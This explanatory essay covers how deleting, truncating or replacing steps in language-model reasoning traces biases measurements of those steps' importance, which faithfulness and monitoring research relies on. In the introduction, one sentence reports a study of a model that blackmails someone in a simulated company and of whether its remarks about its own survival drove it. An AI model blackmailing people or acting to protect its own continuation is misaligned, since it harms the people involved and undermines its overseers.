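# How removing reasoning steps distorts measurements of their importance

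## Reasoning traces and why an edited one can be unfamiliar to the model

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to a few thousand words of plans, calculations, recalled facts, backtracking and repetition, and probably only some of it affects the answer. To find out which parts do, researchers usually remove a sentence, rewrite it or stop the trace early, then check whether the model still gives the same answer.

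Removing a sentence from a reasoning trace creates a new input, often of a kind the model has rarely had to continue. The answer may change because the sentence contributed to the reasoning, or because the edited text is unfamiliar. The answer may also stay the same only because the model filled in what was missing. A single comparison of the answers before and after the removal cannot distinguish these cases.

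People measure the importance of reasoning steps for several reasons. The best known is to test faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning a model states is the reasoning that produced its answer. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main motives for editing traces, along with steering models and shortening traces. Safety researchers who hope to monitor models by reading their traces need to know which sentences matter. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's remarks about its own survival drive it to blackmail someone in a simulated company, and found that they had little effect. Engineers want to avoid generating text that has no effect, and *TRACES* (2026) labels steps by type so that a system can stop early. Others use importance scores to study training. *How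 Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found that after reinforcement learning, a model's statements about carried digits in long addition scored higher than matched random controls.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model writes its reasoning trace this way, closes it with a marker, and then writes its answer the same way, with the whole trace still in its input. Line 40 of a trace can affect line 90 only through its text and the activations the model computes over that text, so editing line 40 changes what every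 later token is conditioned on.

Reasoning traces have no official divisions. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) divide them into sentences, arguing that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several moves. Their twenty traces, from a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard mathematics problems, averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Other researchers split traces at cue words such as "wait" or "alternatively", a practice reviewed in *ARBOR* (2026). Here, a step means one unit of a trace, usually a sentence or a block between blank lines.

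Suppose a school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils, finds 15 pencils broken, and wants to know how many it can use. A model might write this (the example is invented):

> 1. Okay, 17 boxes of 24, so that's 17 × 24 = 398.
> 2. Hmm, wait, 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so it's 408.
> 3. Taking the 15 broken pencils from 408 leaves 393.

Suppose we keep lines 1 and 2 and have the model write the rest, through to a final answer. This is one rollout. The software draws tokens at random, so a second rollout from the same point may end differently. The tally of answers over many rollouts is the answer distribution at that point. Bogdan and colleagues drew 100 rollouts per sentence. Suppose that in this example, 90 of 100 rollouts end in 393 and 10 end in 383, the result of subtracting from the uncorrected 398. With a different second line in place of the correction, suppose 60 end in 393 and 40 in 383.

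Researchers usually put the difference between two such distributions into one number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over answers a, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

With P as the distribution without the correction and Q as the one with it, this gives 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31. Identical distributions give zero. The measure is not symmetric. Swapping P and Q here gives about 0.23, so researchers have to state which order they used. It also becomes infinite when an answer appears under P but never under Q, which happens easily with 100 samples and forces researchers to smooth their counts. Because the measure is never negative, a step that corrects the answer can get the same score as one that makes it wrong. The phrase "some other second line" also leaves open which line to use, and different alternatives define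 different kinds of importance.

### Which traces a model meets in training

Developers teach models to reason in two main ways. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, they supply complete traces and adjust the model to make each token more probable given the ones before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the better-scoring text more likely.

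DeepSeek-R1's training is well documented. According to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the model was first fine-tuned to imitate a few thousand conversational traces, then trained by reinforcement learning on 16 sampled outputs per question, then put through a second round of each. The second round of fine-tuning mostly used the model's own writing. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that it used about 600,000 reasoning samples from the model at that stage, and that the developers kept only those with correct responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds the same basic sequence in the Qwen3 models. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, as the "standard paradigm". In on-policy distillation,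 the model writes the trace and a stronger teacher model grades it token by token.

The basic form of this training recipe includes no traces with a sentence missing from the middle. The traces the model imitates are complete, and in reinforcement learning the model adds each token to text it has just written. An on-policy method learns "only at the reasoning states its current policy visits" (*Thinking Seeds*, 2026).

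Exposure bias is the closest problem to trace editing that training researchers have studied. A model learns from reference text but in use has to continue its own. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains that once the model leaves the reference path, its predictions depend on contexts that training may not have covered. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares imitation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. A student model that makes an early mistake its teacher never makes can drift ever farther from the contexts it saw in training. Editing a trace puts the model in a similar situation, except that a researcher causes the departure.

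It is less clear how much damage an unfamiliar context does. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned training on teachers' traces recovered the teachers' abilities about as well as training on the student's own traces, despite the mismatch. An unfamiliar context is therefore not necessarily harmful, and measuring the size of the effect requires experiments on edited traces.

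Training also determines small habits of style, such as how often a model writes "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports that in the open model OLMo-3, the word occurs at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens in pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces. A trace can therefore be unlike what a model would write even when its arithmetic is correct.

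### Unfamiliar compared with what

Almost every long trace a model writes is one it has never seen, so novelty alone can't be the problem with an edited trace. "Off-distribution" therefore has to mean more than "the model has never seen this", although it is often used as shorthand for that. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) counted word sequences in the output of earlier language models and found that most sequences of five words or more did not occur in the training text. Nearly all sequences longer than six words were new. Human writing also contains many new sequences, including 31 percent of the three-word sequences in a held-out set of Wikipedia articles.

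Low probability is the better criterion, but it has to be judged against how improbable the model's text normally is, because any long trace is extremely improbable as a whole. If each token had a probability of 0.8, a trace of 4,208 tokens would have a total probability of roughly 10 to the power −408 and still be typical of the model. The comparison can be made using each token's surprisal, −ln p, which is 0.22 for a token with probability 0.8 and 9.2 for one with probability 1 in 10,000. An ordinary trace has many tokens with low surprisal and some with higher surprisal, while an edited trace may have an exceptional spike where the text before the cut meets the text after it.

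The probability of an edited reasoning trace depends on whether it is measured under the distribution of the training data or that of the model's own output. An edit can be unusual under one and ordinary under the other.

An edited trace can be familiar to a model from its training data even if the model would be unlikely to produce it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's developers randomly shortened 3 percent of the reasoning traces in the fine-tuning data and followed each with the original answer, so that users could cap how long its models think. The model therefore learned from traces that stop abruptly and are followed by an answer, though on its own it would presumably seldom stop at any given point in mid-calculation.

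Conversely, an edit can produce text that the model is likely to write but that is rare in its training data. Suppose a small model trained only to imitate a larger one often writes 17 × 24 = 398, while its teacher almost never does. Replacing a correct line with this error would be such an edit. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a student trained only on a teacher's traces does not encounter its own imperfect intermediate states, and so has difficulty recovering from them. Reinforcement learning narrows the gap between the model's output and its training data because it trains the model on its own traces.

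Training data can strongly affect how a model reacts when its reasoning is cut short. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) compares an earlier model before and after shortened traces were added to its fine-tuning data. Before the change, the model made up for the lost thinking by writing a longer final answer, and it sometimes went on thinking after the closing marker. After the change, the longer answers disappeared and the responses were consistently well formed. Anyone measuring the importance of the cut steps on the first version would also have measured this behaviour, and might well have scored the steps too low because the model could redo the lost work in its answer.

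Models differ in which edited traces they have been trained on, so an edit that is familiar to one may be unfamiliar to another. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Mellum 2 dropped samples that exceeded the training length instead of shortening them. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trains models on local corrections to their own failed traces, which makes some kinds of edit familiar to them. Checking what a model has seen requires access to its training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) comes with its post-training datasets, but the developers of many open-weight models do not disclose what went into their earlier training. Checking how likely a given continuation was under the model is easier, since it only requires running the model and reading its token probabilities.

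The terms on-policy and off-policy refer to that second reference distribution. They come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which here is the next token. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what comes before it, and off-policy otherwise. By this definition, handwritten sentences are off-policy, and so are sentences that the same model wrote in a different context. Good reasoning can also be off-policy. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) notes that a curated set of worked solutions can contain tokens to which the current model gives a probability near zero. NVIDIA's shortened traces are off-policy too, even though they are in the training data.

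*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested whether models use the content of their traces or only benefit from the extra computation that a long text allows. It replaced each trace with one of similar length about a different question, and the probability of the original answer fell on average for every model. This is good evidence that the words matter in some way. But a trace about another question is extremely off-policy, so the size of the fall combines the effect of losing useful reasoning with the effect of adding irrelevant reasoning.

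### What a deletion leaves behind

Deletion looks like the gentlest edit, since it adds nothing. Here is the pencil trace without its second line:

> Okay, 17 boxes of 24, so that's 17 × 24 = 398.
> Taking the 15 broken pencils from 408 leaves 393.

The last line now uses 408, a result that does not appear earlier. The argument jumps, because a reader who has just seen 398 expects 383. The style also changes from loose talk to a clipped textbook sentence, without the "wait" that normally precedes this model's corrections. The model wrote both remaining lines, but it would be unlikely to write the last straight after the first, so the edit is off-policy.

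The model may then copy 393 from the last line, which makes the correction look unimportant even though the model originally used it to reach that answer. It may recompute 17 × 24 and arrive at 393 again. Or it may use the 398 and answer 383, in which case part of the measured effect comes from a contradiction that the deletion created.

Some gaps are normal in a model's reasoning, so a jump does not prove that someone has tampered with a trace. Participants in a study for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) struggled to follow models' reasoning, and one complained of steps that "make abrupt jumps". A deletion that leaves a similar gap may do little harm.

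Models also do not reliably notice edits to their traces. Napa and colleagues altered the traces of four recent open models and warned the models that this might have happened. Even when the entire second half of a trace was missing, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than guessing. When told that one step had been removed, the models identified where only a few percent of the time on one of those sets, whereas they located an inserted irrelevant step in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases. However, these tests rely on what a model reports, and a deletion can shift next-token probabilities at the join without the model reporting it. A model's failure to flag a deletion is therefore weak evidence that its reasoning was undisturbed.

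## Deciding which kind of importance to measure

A step's importance is the difference between what happens with the step and what happens without it. "Without it" is ambiguous because something always takes the step's place, whether a gap, a different sentence, or an early end to the reasoning. The step's importance is therefore undefined until the researcher specifies the alternative.

Here is an invented trace for the question "What is 17 × 24 + 9?"

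> 1. I'll multiply first, then add the 9.
> 2. 17 × 24 = 408.
> 3. 408 + 9 = 417.
> 4. Check: 17 × 25 is 425, minus 17 is 408, plus 9 is 417. Good.

Suppose the model answers 417 in 98 percent of runs when it has the whole trace, and we want to know how much line 2 matters. Three common edits give three different results (these rates are invented too):

| Edit | Lines the model receives | Runs ending in 417 | Drop |
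|---|---|---|---|
| Delete line 2 and keep the rest | 1, 3, 4 | 98% | 0 points |
| Cut before line 2 and force an answer | 1 | 35% | 63 points |
| Cut before line 2 and let the model continue | 1 | 97% | 1 point |

Deleting line 2 changes nothing because line 3 still contains 408. Forcing an answer right after line 1 makes the answer much worse because the model has no product to work from and cannot write one out first. If the model can continue reasoning from line 1, it writes the multiplication again.

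The three scores would differ even if the model's training had included so many gaps, cuts and forced answers that the edited text was no longer unusual. This is because each edit makes a different comparison. One compares line 2 with the same later lines without it, another with no further reasoning, and the third with whatever the model would write next.

The forced answer also removes lines 3 and 4, so the 63 points are not due to line 2 alone. To isolate line 2's effect, a researcher can force an answer just before the line and again just after it. If the rate after line 2 is 95 percent, the line adds 60 points. Bogdan and colleagues compared this kind of score with one based on rollouts in which a different sentence replaces the original. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while plans and expressions of uncertainty scored highest in the rollouts, probably because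 a plan can make a later calculation almost inevitable. Line 1 scores low with forced answers because the model still lacks the product at that point. Rollouts give line 2 a low score if the model would nearly always write it anyway.

Researchers also have to choose which answer to count. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a step's effect on reaching the correct answer from its effect on reaching the model's original answer. When the original answer was wrong, only the second effect bears on faithfulness. The formulas below use the rate of one chosen answer, which, unlike the KL divergence, shows whether a step made that answer more or less likely.

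### Keeping the later steps or rewriting them

Let B be the question and the text before a step, s the step, s′ its alternative, and L the later steps of the original trace. Let F(text) be the rate of the chosen answer when the model must answer immediately after the text, and R(text) the rate when it can continue reasoning first. Then:

Direct effect = F(B, s, L) − F(B, s′, L)

Total effect = R(B, s) − R(B, s′)

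The direct effect is the effect of a change when the later steps stay as they were, while the total effect also includes how the model rewrites those steps in response. With an empty s′, the direct effect of line 2 is 0.98 − 0.98 = 0. If s′ is instead the wrong product "17 × 24 = 398", and the model catches the mistake in only 40 percent of rollouts, the total effect is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58.

These terms come from the statistics of cause and effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates them with a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, so the pill indirectly lowers that risk by preventing pregnancy. The direct and indirect effects could both be large and still nearly cancel out, leaving a total effect near zero.

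A direct effect also depends on the values at which the researcher holds the intermediate variables. Pearl gives the example of a drug that helps a patient only in combination with aspirin, which the patient takes only when given the drug. If we hold aspirin at zero, its level without treatment, the drug has no direct effect, but if we hold it at a positive dose, the drug works. Pearl calls the direct effect "natural" when the intermediate variables are held at the values they would have had without treatment, and "controlled" when the experimenter picks the values. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had already defined the natural version in 1992 as the "pure direct effect", and the two versions are equal in linear models.

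Language models are not linear, and the wording of later steps can matter as much as the aspirin. Suppose line 3 had been "Adding 9 to that gives the total", which doesn't repeat the 408, and the trace had ended there. Deleting line 2 would then remove the only copy of 408, so line 2's direct effect would be large. The multiplication does the same job in both traces, but its score depends on whether the model happened to repeat the result.

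Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, tests such measures on a four-step chain simple enough to solve by hand. One step retrieves a value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later step copies that value correctly 90 percent of the time, and the outcome is the average of the retrieved and copied values. The other two steps are unrelated to the outcome. In the worked case, the original run retrieves a 1, copies it correctly and has an outcome of 1.

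Mahale shows that redrawing a step and everything after it, then subtracting the original outcome, gives the useless opening step a score of −0.50, the same as the retrieval. Redrawing the opening step also redraws the retrieval, so the opening step's score includes the effect of changing the retrieval. The formula for the total effect above avoids this by using fresh rollouts on both sides of the comparison. The average outcome is then 0.5 whichever opening step we fix, so the opening step's effect is zero, while fixing the retrieval at 1 gives 0.95, compared with an average of 0.5.

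Mahale's solution is to reuse the original run's random draws for the later steps. This gives the useless steps a score of exactly zero, but a zero score doesn't prove that a step was useless. In about one run in ten, the copying step inverts the retrieved value, and the retrieval's indirect effect exactly cancels its direct effect, which has a size of 0.25, leaving a total effect of zero.

Something similar happens when a model makes a mistake and corrects it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had fallen. In the pencil trace, the right answer depends on the correction in line 2, and the correction depends on the error in line 1, but the model would presumably also have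 reached 393 without the error.

Measuring direct effects is also difficult because keeping the later steps fixed often produces unlikely text. When a redraw changes the retrieved value in Mahale's chain, the copying step would have produced its pinned value only one time in ten. Traces have a similar problem, because later lines usually follow from the line the researcher changed.

Bogdan and colleagues compared the two kinds of effect in real traces. They approximated direct effects by blocking the model's attention to one sentence while it processed later ones, and total effects by resampling. The two measures had an average correlation of only 0.20, which rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where indirect routes are shorter. Some of the disagreement is expected because the measures capture different things, but sampling noise and the unnatural blocking of attention could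 also contribute.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A step is necessary if the answer would have been lost without it, and sufficient if adding it would produce an answer that was otherwise missing. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) gives the standard definitions, for a cause X and an outcome Y:

Probability of necessity = P(Y would fail without X | X and Y both occurred)

Probability of sufficiency = P(Y would occur with X | neither occurred)

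A step's probability of necessity and its probability of sufficiency can differ even when they come from the same experiment. In the arithmetic example, forced answers are right 35 percent of the time before line 2 and 95 percent after it. If the line never turns a right answer into a wrong one, 60 of every 100 runs fail without it and succeed with it. Those 60 are among the 95 runs that succeed with the line, so its probability of necessity is 60/95, or 0.63. They are also among the 65 that fail without it, so its probability of sufficiency is 60/65, or 0.92.

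Researchers who use the word "necessity" do not always measure the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replace a step with a corrupted version and let a model rewrite everything after it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, make small random changes to a step's numbers and force an answer straight away. In the notation above, with B′ for earlier text whose numbers they have also changed, their two measures are:

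Necessity = F(B, s) − F(B, s′)

Sufficiency = F(B′, s) − F(B′, s′)

The check in line 4 shows why both measures are useful. Its necessity is close to zero because line 3 already contains 417. But suppose lines 2 and 3 had contained 418 and 427 instead. If the model then followed the check and answered 417, the check would have high sufficiency. If the model answered 427, the check would be what Zhao and colleagues call decorative, meaning that it looks like verification but doesn't influence the answer.

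Zhao and colleagues average the absolute values of the necessity and sufficiency measures. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, about 35 percent of steps from the open model Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60 percent of steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The two measures often gave different results for the same step. These findings are useful, but the sufficiency measure relies on traces in which every earlier step contains altered numbers, and a model would rarely write such a trace itself.

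The disagreement arises from how the parts combine to produce an output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss experiments that copy internal activations from one run of a model into another. If an output requires both parts A and B, breaking either one destroys it, but repairing only one when both are broken does not restore it. If either part is enough, breaking one has no effect, but repairing one restores the output. Tests of necessity therefore find parts that work jointly but miss interchangeable ones, while tests of sufficiency do the reverse.

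### Why redundant steps get small scores

Reasoning traces have many interchangeable parts because models repeat results and check them. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In an example that Mueller borrows, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so someone who tests by removing one cause at a time would conclude that neither rock broke it.

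Mueller notes that redundant parts inside a network usually add to each other's effects, so each part's effect remains somewhat measurable. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70 percent of a lost contribution, leaving about 30 percent to measure. Redundancy in text can be more complete. If a trace contains the number 408 three times, for example, the model may need only one.

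*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) bounds the effect of removing a step. If a model has k independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer, then removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them. A model that reasoned in several ways would therefore look as if its reasoning were decorative. A low deletion score is good evidence that the model can reach the same answer without the step, but weak evidence that it didn't use the step.

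Scores for single steps also fail to add up. Treat lines 2 and 3 together as "the working" and line 4 as "the check", and suppose forced answers are right at these rates:

| Text after line 1 | Runs ending in 417 |
|---|---|
| Working and check | 98% |
| Working only | 97% |
| Check only | 96% |
| Neither | 35% |

Removing the working lowers the score by 2 points and removing the check lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 63. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, accounts for this by averaging each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. The working adds 62 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 32. The check adds 61 or 1, for an average of 31. Together, the two averages equal the 63 points lost when both parts are removed.

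*SkillShapley* (2026) applied this method to steps in written instructions for AI agents. On three sets of instructions, deleting the steps with the highest Shapley values reduced performance faster than deleting the steps that ranked highest when each was removed alone. That supports using the method to decide which steps can safely be cut. But the edits it relies on are no more natural than single removals, and exact calculation requires testing every subset of steps, which is impossible for a trace of 144 sentences.

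Measured redundancy also depends on how researchers divide a trace. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), redundancy was 0.51 when traces were divided into sentences and 0.33 when they were divided into paragraphs. It was also higher on easy problems (0.58) than on hard ones (0.34).

Steps can look redundant because the model could already answer the problem before it started reasoning. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut correct traces short, forced the model to answer, and looked for the shortest opening that still led to the right answer. Across four models and two sets of mathematics problems, they could cut between 61 and 93 percent of steps from the end. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median trace needed only its first step. The model may have been able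 to answer many of these problems with no trace at all, in which case the result is better evidence about the problems than about the steps. When GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning trace of its own, answered from the same openings, the removable share fell to between 31 and 60 percent.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, avoid this problem by keeping only questions that the model gets wrong at least four times out of five without reasoning. They also cut off each trace once it suffices for the answer. Even so, their best method needed only 18 to 31 percent of the remaining steps.

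### Separating importance from bias

Once a researcher has chosen the kind of importance to measure, the effect of an unfamiliar edit can be defined exactly. Let a be the answer rate on the intact trace, b the rate after the edit, and c the rate on a natural trace that lacks the step, meaning one the model could plausibly have written. Then:

a − b = (a − c) + (c − b)

The measured drop is a − b, and the step's importance is a − c. The remainder, c − b, is the bias, which is the difference between losing the step naturally and losing it through this particular edit. Splitting the drop this way doesn't require two separate mechanisms in the model. The split compares the text the model received with another text, so it applies even if the received text is the only cause of a trained model's drop.

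The bias can have either sign, as two invented cases show:

| Case | a | b | c | Importance (a − c) | Bias (c − b) | Measured drop (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit confuses the model | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| The model recovers from the edit | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.38 | 0.02 |

In the confusion case, the step was worth 10 points, but the strange text caused a further 25-point drop, so the measurement overestimates the step's importance. In the recovery case, the step was worth 40 points, but the model restored the missing content, copied it from a later line or ignored the change, so the step looks almost useless. If both happen in the same set of traces, the average importance score may be about right even though the scores of individual steps are badly wrong.

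The size of the bias depends on c, and c depends on the alternative. In the arithmetic example, deleting line 2 leaves both a and b at 0.98, for a measured drop of zero. Whether zero is correct depends on what the model would have written instead:

| Alternative to line 2, with later steps rewritten | c | Importance | Bias of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 is 340, plus 68 is 408" | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
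| The total, with no working | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| "17 × 24 = 398" | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.58 |

A researcher can also average over the alternatives, weighting each by how often the model writes it. If the model writes these three in 70, 25 and 5 percent of the cases where it doesn't write line 2, then c is about 0.91 and the importance about 0.07. Du and colleagues also include the original step in the average, which makes importance the same as "advantage" in reinforcement learning. They point out that a step can then be logically necessary and still score zero, if the model would reliably have produced its content anyway.

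For the direct effect, the relevant alternative has to lead naturally into lines 3 and 4, which stay unchanged. "I'll start with the product" might work. Line 3 would still contain 408 for the model to use, c would be about 0.98, and deletion would have almost no bias. Deletion can therefore be accurate for a direct effect but very inaccurate for a total effect.

Nikankin and colleagues include naturalness in their definition of importance. A shortened trace must lead to the right answer, and the model must also assign it a reasonably high probability given the question. Without the second condition, the single sentence "The answer is 417" would count as sufficient reasoning. They measure probability by perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in the shortened trace, so a long trace could still pass with one very improbable transition.

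The closest precedent for splitting the drop this way is Li and Janson's work on networks' internal parts, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). They distinguish "deletion", the loss of the information a component carried, from "spoofing", the harm done by a replacement value that misleads the rest of the network. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. In GPT-2-small, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, this caused only 11 percent as much damage for the median component as replacing its output with zeros, and 33 percent as much as replacing it with its average. Most of the damage from these usual methods therefore came from the replacement values.

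Li and Janson's baseline is the best the network can do without information from the component, so any damage beyond that is an overestimate of the component's importance. For a reasoning step, the baseline is what the model would naturally have done without the step. An edited trace can do better than that if it still contains the missing result, so removing a step can also lead to an underestimate of its importance.

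## Deleting steps and cutting traces short

The importance measurements that need the least compute use only text the model has already written. A researcher splits a trace into steps, removes some of them, and then either forces an answer or lets the model continue. No second model has to write replacement text, which is probably one reason these methods are still used. Most versions leave something unusual in the model's input, and its location, which varies between versions, affects whether the score overstates or understates a step's importance.

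### From a trace to a score

Small changes to the splitting rule seem to matter little. Zhai and colleagues split traces at blank lines and before words such as "so" and "wait", then merged any piece shorter than 12 words into the one before it. When they tried minimums between 6 and 24 words, their estimate of how much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could be removed changed by less than one percentage point.

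Deleting step i from a trace of n steps joins steps 1 to i − 1 directly to steps i + 1 to n. Keeping a subset means deleting many steps at once. Truncating at step i leaves only steps 1 to i − 1. *LIFT* (2025) gives a typical score for truncation, where q is the question and a is the answer:

Truncation score of step i = ln P(a | q, steps 1 to n) − ln P(a | q, steps 1 to i − 1)

If the answer has a probability of 0.98 after the whole trace and 0.35 after the truncated one, the score is ln(0.98/0.35), or 1.03. Like the forced-answer drop in the arithmetic example, this score measures the combined effect of step i and the later steps.

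For deletion, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a benchmark's score that averages over the whole trace:

Trace score = (1/n) · Σ | P(a | whole trace) − P(a | trace without step i) |

Averaging across steps can hide an important step in a long trace. If one step out of 100 contributes 50 percentage points and the others are redundant, the trace's average score is 0.005, which wrongly suggests that its answer hardly depends on the reasoning.

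Researchers often force an answer by adding the marker that closes the model's reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "The answer is". Nikankin and colleagues used one phrase for DeepSeek and OLMo models and another for GPT-OSS, to match how each model normally presents its answer.

A truncated trace is the model's own text up to the cut. Each remaining token has exactly the probability it had in the original run, because the model conditions only on earlier text. *LIFT* gives this as an advantage of truncation, since there is no inconsistent step to disturb the later text. But forcing an answer at the cut is unnatural, because the model might almost never stop there. For example, it might end its reasoning after "I'll multiply first, then add the 9" in only one run out of 10,000. Letting the model continue avoids this problem, but the model can then write the missing step again.

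Deleting a step leaves a gap in the trace, but the model is still forced to answer at the end of a finished argument, where an answer normally comes. The model also wrote every step after the gap with the deleted step in its input.

### Early answering and filler tokens

Much of this practice goes back to tests that predate current reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted a 175-billion-parameter assistant to think step by step on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 pieces of reasoning per question. The samples averaged four sentences, compared with 144 in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied.

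The early-answering test cuts the reasoning off before the first sentence, then after each sentence in turn, and takes the model's most likely answer at each point. The test measures how often this answer matches the one given after the full reasoning. Its summary figure, the area over the curve, is roughly the share of answers that differ, averaged over all the cutting points. It is zero if the answer never changes.

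| Questions | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
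| School science, harder (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| School science, easier (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on the algebra problems and less than 10 percent of the time on the three science sets. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is settled, and they concluded that the amount of post hoc reasoning varies widely between tasks. They were surprised that this amount had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. Reasoning changed the answer second most often on the logic questions, although it raised accuracy there by only one point.

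On the easier science questions, the model was right 96 percent of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two answers could differ in at most about 8 percent of cases, no matter how the model used its reasoning.

As with deletion, the model may have used the missing text even if its answer doesn't change. In the full run, the model might copy its answer from the last sentence of the reasoning, and in the truncated run it might recall the same answer from training. The test would give the same result if the reasoning had never mattered. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that they had no independent way to check their tests against the model's real reasoning.

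The same problem affects the finding about model size in "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning". On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one, and the paper concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. But a larger model can also answer more questions without reasoning, which lowers its score. The score therefore measures how much a model needs its reasoning, which may differ from how much the model uses it.

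In the filler-token test, Lanham and colleagues checked whether reasoning helps only because a longer text gives the model more computation. They replaced all of the reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning sample for the question. Accuracy did not rise, so they concluded that extra computation alone does not explain the benefit. Accuracy fell slightly on two tasks, and they suggest this may be because such strings lie outside the model's training distribution. If so, the same effect could have hidden a small benefit from the extra computation.

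Researchers now often use filler for a different purpose, which reverses the direction of the error. *CASE* (2026) measures how often the answer changes when dots replace the trace, and treats more frequent changes as stronger reliance on the reasoning. But an unfamiliar input can also change the answer by confusing the model, which makes the model look more reliant on its reasoning than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the trace with a single "..." because earlier work had found non-repeating filler more reliable. A single "..." is presumably less strange to the model, but it makes the test nearly the same as having the model answer with no reasoning.

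### Deleting one step at a time

Deleting a single step from a modern reasoning trace rarely changes the answer. Zhai and colleagues tested 11,549 steps from four models, and removing a step flipped a judge model's answer in 205 cases, or 1.8 percent. On grade-school problems, the share ranged from zero for DeepSeek-R1 to 8.9 percent for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

They conclude that more than 90 percent of steps are individually dispensable, but much of this is probably because the end of a trace usually contains the answer. On competition problems, the judge always found the right answer from the last 5 percent of QwQ-32B's steps, and at least 96 percent of the time from the last 5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's. Given only the opening steps, it needed at least half the trace to be right 75 to 85 percent of the time. Deleting a step before the ending therefore usually leaves the answer in the text.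 The judge was also a different model from the one that wrote the trace, so the test shows whether the remaining text contains the answer, not which steps the original model relied on.

Their truncation test, in which most traces needed only a short opening to reach the right answer, has a different weakness. It uses the earliest cut at which the forced answer is right, so a lucky guess after step 1 makes every later step count as redundant, even if the model would have answered wrongly after step 2.

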